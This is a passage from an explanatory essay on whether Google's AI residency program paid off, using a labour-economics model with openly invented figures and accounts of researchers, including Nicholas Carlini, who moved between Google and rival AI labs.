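In the model that Acemoglu and Pischke used, an employer's profit from training depends on the chance that the trainee stays, the gap between the value of the trainee's work and pay, and the cost of the training. The same idea gives a simple estimate for a residency:

net gain per resident = p × g × T − C

Here *p* is the share of residents who convert, *g* is the yearly gain from each convert, *T* is the number of years converts stay, and *C* is the cost of the residency year. The gain is the extra profit compared with hiring someone else for the same job, after paying the convert's salary.

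The numbers below are invented, since Google has not published the real ones. Suppose a year costs $250,000 per resident, including salary, mentors' time and computing. Suppose also that 60% of residents take permanent jobs at Google, where each is worth an extra $100,000 a year and stays for four years.

| Assumption | Calculation | Net gain per resident |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.6 × $100,000 × 4 − $250,000 | −$10,000 |
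| Converts stay six years | 0.6 × $100,000 × 6 − $250,000 | $110,000 |
| Only 40% convert | 0.4 × $100,000 × 4 − $250,000 | −$90,000 |
| Each resident's research is worth $50,000 | Starting case + $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Pay rises to match productivity, as in Becker's theory | 0.6 × $0 × 4 − $250,000 | −$250,000 |

In the starting case, Google would break even if 62.5% of residents converted. If each resident's research during the year was worth $50,000, Google would need only 50% to convert. Discounting later gains, as Becker did, worsens the result. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the starting case loses about $60,000 per resident.

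A single departure also matters little in this example. In a class of 30, 18 people would convert and bring in $7.2 million over four years. If one of them joined Anthropic after two years, Google would lose $200,000 of that, or less than 3%.

Google lost nothing more when a resident who had left for a doctorate later joined OpenAI. It lost its chance to benefit from training Guan when Guan left for Stanford in 2017, and the loss would have been the same if Guan had become a professor instead of joining OpenAI.

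This calculation leaves out the harm a stronger competitor could do to Google's business. That harm could easily exceed the cost of training, especially if someone who left helped build a popular product. The harm is likely to be smaller for safety research, because companies publish more of it. Google's researchers can read the papers on Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment and use the ideas.

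### What Google got in return

Google got more than 30 published papers from the first class of residents within about a year, and residents who stayed on as employees, such as Azalia Mirhoseini and Jacob Austin, later contributed to its AI chips and its Gemini models.

Some researchers also return to Google. Fort and Mirhoseini both worked at Google DeepMind after Anthropic. Barret Zoph had been a vice president of research at OpenAI, according to Reuters, before he took the same title at Google DeepMind in August 2026. Google thus got him back with experience he had gained on another company's payroll. The Next Web described researchers as circulating between the leading laboratories, but noted that two years earlier almost all the movement had been away from Google.

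Google's competitors also lose staff to rivals. Fortune (2026) reported that Thinking Machines Lab, then valued at $12 billion, lost founding team members Zoph, Luke Metz and Samuel Schoenholz to OpenAI.

Google has had more expensive losses than its former residents. In June 2026, Google DeepMind lost Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the Transformer paper, to OpenAI. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to bring in Shazeer and part of his team from the start-up Character.ai, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Two days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, said he was leaving for Anthropic.

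### Why trained people leave

When Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine learning systems, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025, he gave a reason other than pay, the main factor in economic models of departures. He was never a resident, having joined Brain as a regular researcher in 2018 after finishing his doctorate.

Carlini wrote in *Career Update* (2025) that Brain had been a dream job and by far the best place for open research, but that getting approval to publish had become much harder since Brain merged with DeepMind. He believed that research on security flaws should be public by default, and that scientific papers should be free of publicity language and lawyers' hedging. He wrote that DeepMind's leaders did not share these beliefs, and that he could publish some of his work only by forcing it through regardless of the rules. He praised his colleagues and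 immediate managers.

Carlini considered starting a non-profit or applying for a university post. He chose Anthropic mainly because he thought he could have the most influence at a company that trained large models, where he could affect their design before release. He also thought he was better at technical work than at advising others. He expected a company job to be easier to leave if it went badly, and he committed to only a year.

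Before deciding, Carlini spent more than twenty hours talking to people at Anthropic, from its founders to junior researchers. They told him that they kept product work private but published safety work because they thought every company needed it. He did not trust the company completely and acknowledged that he might have received special assurances. His account also gives only one side of the dispute, and he kept the details of his complaints private.

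Even so, Carlini's account is useful to compare with Raffel's from 2017. Raffel stayed at Brain partly because he could choose his own problems and share his results freely. He thought that centring its work on TensorFlow, a free public tool, encouraged that openness. Eight years later, Carlini left because he felt he had lost much the same freedom. Google might have kept him with a different publication policy, but not by training fewer people.

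It is unconfirmed whether former residents left for similar reasons. Guan, Fort and Choquette-Choo have made no known public statement comparable to Carlini's. Olsson noted in 2018 that Google AI had no designated safety team, which may have pushed some people towards OpenAI. That reason was weaker by 2024, when the former resident Alex Irpan could move to a safety team without leaving Google.

### The best arguments on each side

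The claim can be defended even if few residents went into safety, because a company may use one researcher's training method on every model it releases. Guan changed fields because of the residency and later led the work on a method that OpenAI used on several generations of models. Google paid for the first year of that career, and OpenAI benefited. Even if Guan also needed a doctorate, the residency led to that particular doctorate.

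The best argument against crediting the residency is that Google trained far more of its rivals' safety researchers by employing them. Carlini worked there for seven years, and Alex Beutel was a senior researcher there before leading safety research at OpenAI. Choquette-Choo was a resident, but his later job at Google, testing models for privacy and security, was much closer to his current work. Google would have lost people like these even if it had never started the residency.
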